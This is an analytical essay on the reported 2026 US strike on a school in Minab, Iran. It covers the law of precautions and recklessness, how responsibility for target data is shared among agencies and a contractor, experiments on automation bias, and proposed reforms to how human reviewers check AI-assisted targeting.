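"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and technology available. The rule therefore doesn't require an attacker to be right every time. But a commander who relies on an intelligence agency must still judge how reliable its information is, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). A report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, prepared for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, says commanders must also set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

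Governments disagree about how much the duty to verify demands. Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, interpret it as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* calls for a good-faith judgment based on the information available at the time. An officer with an old record and no recent image might meet the American standard more easily, though the manual also treats precautions as affirmative duties.

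In 2023, the Pentagon added to its manual a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (Articles of War, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, 2023). A false target record can defeat this presumption because the record is itself information that a building is military. The presumption would help more if the reviewer also had contrary evidence, such as the analyst's note about the Minab school.

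### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who sincerely mistakes a school for a base breaks the rule of distinction, which forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes the rule as objective, meaning that the target must actually be military. The United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which it is enough to believe sincerely and reasonably that the target is military. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the attack lawful, although it may make the attacker less culpable.

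Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that a good-faith mistake violates distinction, but thinks the Minab strike almost certainly violated the separate duty to take precautions. So whether or not such a mistake violates distinction, investigators have to ask what the planners did to check the building.

Two hypothetical cases show where reasonableness matters. In one, an officer examines last week's images, compares them with two independent reports and is fooled by a well-made decoy. In the other, an officer approves a ten-year-old target entry despite a warning about its age. Both officers may be sincere, but the second has a much weaker claim to have done everything feasible. The *Law of War Manual* says that mistakes and accidents are not by themselves violations of the duty to take precautions, a principle that would protect the first officer better than the second.

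### Legal assessments of the Minab strike

| Assessment | Did the attackers take feasible precautions? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | No | Not under the Rome Statute, on the facts then known |
| Rona | Almost certainly not | Unclear in international law; yes under American law |
| Human Rights Watch | No | Yes, if those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly |
| Boothby | Leaves this open | Only if they intended to attack civilians or a civilian object, with the required knowledge |
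| UN fact-finding mission | No | Reasonable grounds to believe so |

The case that the attackers failed to take adequate precautions is strong. The building was a fixed site, its use as a school was visible in commercial satellite pictures, and journalists identified it from public sources. Human Rights Watch's *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) concludes that the strike cannot be "boiled down to a blameless mistake." Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, reports that more than 100 US-based experts in international law judged on April 2 that the strike had probably been unlawful, and that it could also be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

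Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, gives the main contrary arguments in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026). He points out that Article 58 of the protocol requires defenders to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations, and that Iran had let a school operate against the wall of a naval base. This is a fair criticism of Iran, but under the protocol one side's violation does not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

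Another objection concerns evidence. Townley observes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that outside bodies often lack internal targeting data and therefore judge attacks by their effects. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission's conclusions about what American officers knew are therefore less secure than those about what the missiles hit, though Washington could have remedied this by answering.

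The mission went further than most of the legal commentators. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it reported in September that the United States had acted recklessly and had attacked the building "while being aware of a substantial risk" that it was civilian. The article, from Reuters, also says the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners may have had a recent false report as well as the old false label, though press accounts of the American inquiry describe only the label.

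News accounts also differ on which crime the mission named. Shalev quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack," while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack." The second fits the facts better. Rona notes that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker doesn't care what it hits, whereas the planners at Minab seem to have chosen individual buildings. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

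### Whether recklessness is enough

Much of the disagreement about war crimes is about whether recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, counts as criminal intent. Human Rights Watch says it does, including in a letter to the US defense secretary after the Kunduz hospital strike, which *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) quotes. Kumar cites a 2003 judgment in which the Yugoslav tribunal held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully.

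The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and American military law usually takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Differing legal traditions partly explain the disagreement over whether recklessness counts as intent. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) notes that in civil-law countries "intent" can sometimes include recklessness, while American lawyers treat the two as fundamentally different.

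The facts about Minab also don't fit easily under either standard. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that data on Iranian targets were old, but no public account shows that the analyst's note about this building reached them. Suppose that each of 1,000 targets independently has a 1 percent chance of being civilian. The chance that none are civilian is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, so a commander can be 99 percent sure of each target and still be almost certain that the list includes a civilian site. A commander who approves the list knowingly accepts that risk, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove what the commander knew about one building.

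Prosecution under American criminal law is another option. Rona argues that the War Crimes Act covers failures of precaution because it incorporates a 1907 rule on sparing buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Schools are not on that list, so the rule would have to be read generously to cover them. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under military law is more realistic, because it requires only that a service member failed to perform a known duty, willfully or through negligence. A prosecutor would still have to connect the failure to a particular person.

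Militaries seldom prosecute such mistakes. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* criticizes the Kunduz investigation for citing no authority that distinguishes "human errors" from violations of the law of war. In 2026, Israel's chief military prosecutor found serious failures behind a strike on vehicles wrongly thought to be carrying Hamas operatives, but no reasonable suspicion of a crime (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The foreign ministers of Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision not to open a criminal investigation "shameful."

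Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan argue in *"Mistakes" in War* that repeated American errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them. This is a good reason to examine the system as well as the officer who gave final approval for a target. That officer may have reasonably relied on the target's file, while more senior people knew that such files were often wrong.

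### Who is responsible for accuracy

| Organization | What it controls | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The database entry and its age warning | Decide whether a command attacks |
| Central Command | Whether to accept the entry, seek new evidence or remove the target | Correct an entry that belongs to another producer |
| Palantir | Which warnings the software displays and which checks it offers | Supply missing intelligence or change the official record |

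The duty in Article 57 falls most directly on Central Command, whose officers planned and approved the attack. Just Security divides it among the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander, and adds that a legal review based on the old label would not have exposed the error. According to New York Times reporting cited by Völkerrechtsblog, officers who find that the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's imagery.

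American doctrine is stricter about verification than about vetting. By Just Security's reading, the joint targeting handbook requires current data and a review of intelligence from all available sources. A separate Joint Chiefs manual lets a commander skip the formal vote by intelligence agencies. A commander who lawfully skips the vote must therefore still verify the target some other way. A simple reform would be to require a written record of what replaced the vote.

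When one organization acts on wrong information from another, nobody may be held responsible. The report on NATO's 1999 campaign advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. That reasoning protects commanders who could not have known better, but it would protect the Minab commanders less well if they had seen and bypassed warnings about the data.

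Palantir's responsibility depends partly on what it promised. A company that supplies a map cannot guarantee every label an agency adds, but it can be responsible for hiding a warning that the data is old or for showing an unchecked target as clear. Contractors have limited financial reason to worry about such defects. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) notes that they are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses. She also supports compensating civilians for wartime accidents, even when nobody has committed a crime.

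### Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Crootof gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. She says the ship's combat system displayed the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. The Navy's inquiry found that a crew member had identified the airliner as a fighter after misreading a transponder signal, while the system's own data showed the aircraft climbing. On that account, the display helped to spread a false label that came from a crew member.

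*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. They varied the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less tested.

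In one study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to a targeting tool could therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at judging it. But the study compared members of the public who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show how training would affect officers.

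Smaller experiments measured the damage from bad advice more directly.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Accuracy with good advice or none | Accuracy with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | Least experienced of 27 radiologists, reading mammograms | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | Most experienced of the same 27 | 82% | 46% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, 2024 | Volunteers deciding whether to kill a possible enemy in a simulation | About 70% | About 50% |
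| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 physicians diagnosing written cases | 85% | 73% |

In the simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, made a choice, and then heard a robot's answer. The robot's answers were random, yet participants reversed their choice in most cases where the two differed. The task resembles a targeting decision, although the volunteers were not soldiers and no lives were at stake.

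The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received unaltered advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

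These results may be too optimistic for targeting, because the machines in the experiments were often wrong. In a 2005 study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who have approved 200 correct target records in a row may similarly be more likely to miss the next false one.

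### When reviewers see only the output

In all these experiments, participants had some evidence besides the machine's advice. The radiologists had the mammogram, and the physicians had the case description. An officer who sees only a ranked list of aircraft, flight times and predicted deaths has no such evidence. As with the invented North and South blocks, the list can be identical for a barracks and a clinic.

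This officer, like a language model whose record doesn't contradict the false descriptions, can do no better than chance at picking out the false targets. Experience and concentration help only when a false description makes something look odd, such as a "barracks" with 800 occupants at noon and none at night.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that a decision aid harms people only if somebody accepts its output and acts on it. They conclude that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs. An upstream error makes this hard even when the software makes it easy to reject an output, because the user may see no reason to do so.

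Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify extends to the AI system itself, so commanders must assess its reliability. That is sensible, but a test that used only correct records would not have revealed the Minab problem. The test should include records known to be false and measure whether officers using the whole system stop the resulting strikes.

### How much time reviewers have

If a command reviews 1,000 targets in one day with twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, it has 480 hours of reviewer time, or about 29 minutes for each target. Keeping twenty reviewers on duty at all times would take sixty people working eight-hour shifts. With only twenty people, each working eight hours, the time falls to less than ten minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, even the round-the-clock team would have less than six minutes for each.

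A reviewer with half an hour might be able to compare a record with a recent picture and a public map, but would rarely have time to obtain a new picture, question a source or wait for another agency to answer.

These figures overstate the time pressure if staff prepared much of the list in advance. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day for twenty days would have more than three hours for each of 1,000 targets. They could examine each target's whole file, then check for changes on the final day. Even a review a month before the war could have found the school at Minab, because the building had changed use about ten years earlier.

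Automatic checks also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In the earlier example, software flagged 65 of 1,000 records, and people needed two hours to settle each flag. That used 130 of the 480 hours and left about 22 minutes for each of the other 935 records.

The time available also affects what is legally feasible. Troops under fire may have only seconds to decide. A government that chooses when to start a war can wait another week, or attack 500 sites on the first day instead of 1,000. It may have military reasons not to, such as surprise, but it should not treat its own deadline as one imposed by the enemy.

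### Designs for better review

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, including one that asked them to decide first. Together, the designs reduced overreliance among 199 participants, who tended to dislike the most effective ones. But deciding first is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's volunteers did so and still deferred to the robot.

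Someone reviewing a target record should also judge from different evidence. An imagery analyst could look at a recent picture without the old label and say what the building is. At Minab, the analyst would have seen painted walls and a sports field before learning that the database listed the site as a naval facility. A second person could then compare the analyst's description with the one in the database. This would take extra staff and would still miss changes indoors.

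A screen could show reviewers the age and origin of the evidence, for example that a site's use was last observed in 2013 and that all later entries were copied from that observation. This addresses upstream errors directly because it gives them information the recommendation leaves out. None of the experiments described here tested such a display. Officers may also ignore a date if many other records carry the same warning, as may have happened before the Minab strike.

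One possible safeguard is to assign someone to argue that the target is civilian. The Air Force's inspector general recommended something similar after the Kabul strike. Research gives the idea only qualified support. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed, and could lead a group to produce more arguments for its initial view.

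Human review would probably work better if the reviewer investigated the target rather than reviewing it for show. The reviewer could search for a school's website, daily phone traffic or a note in another database, and have authority to put the target on hold until somebody resolved what the search found. The command should judge the reviewer by the quality of the search rather than the number of targets approved.

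**Warnings that require a recorded reason.** In a randomized medical trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly unavoidable warning against prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of these warnings, compared with 13.5 percent of cases in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

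A command should therefore reserve such warnings for strong evidence, such as a school mapped at the aim point, and give officers a quick way to appeal. Typing a reason into a box may become a formality, so someone outside the approval chain should read a sample of the reasons.

The extra work should also fall on the person who overrides the warning. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. If an officer has to complete a long form to question a target but can approve it with one click, the software will discourage officers from reporting doubts.

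### What IAPS, CSET and SIPRI recommend

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. They also want people to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and they call for logs, legal reviews and training.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interface design, and regular reviews of the policies under which organizations use automated systems. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published Blanchard and Bruun's report, mostly makes recommendations to governments. It asks them to consider separate international talks on decision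 aids, draw on existing work on autonomous weapons, and fund further research.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A named accountable person (IAPS) | Plausible, but the experiments described here did not test it. |
| Careful review of every target (IAPS) | Weak if reviewers lack independent evidence or have only minutes. |
| Training and qualification (IAPS and CSET) | Mixed: experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better, but AI-trained physicians still followed some of it. |
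| Better interface design (CSET) | The best supported, mainly by experiments outside the military. |
| International talks and more research (SIPRI) | Not a review method that an experiment could test, though the lack of military trials supports the call for research. |

IAPS's proposal for a named person could help with the gap between organizations, but only if that person has the authority to delay a strike and access to the original evidence. Otherwise, the command may only have chosen in advance whom to blame. Logs would show investigators which evidence and warnings the officer had seen, but they would not stop a false record.

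CSET's emphasis on design has better evidence behind it, but most of that evidence concerns people who had correct information and failed to use it. The Pentagon could use exercises to test the harder case, in which the information itself is false. It could insert harmless false records into a practice target list and randomly assign officers to different review screens. Some officers should see only the decision aid's recommendation, while others also see a recent unlabeled picture and the date of the last real observation. Comparing how many false targets each group stopped and how many valid ones it delayed would show how much the added evidence improves the review.
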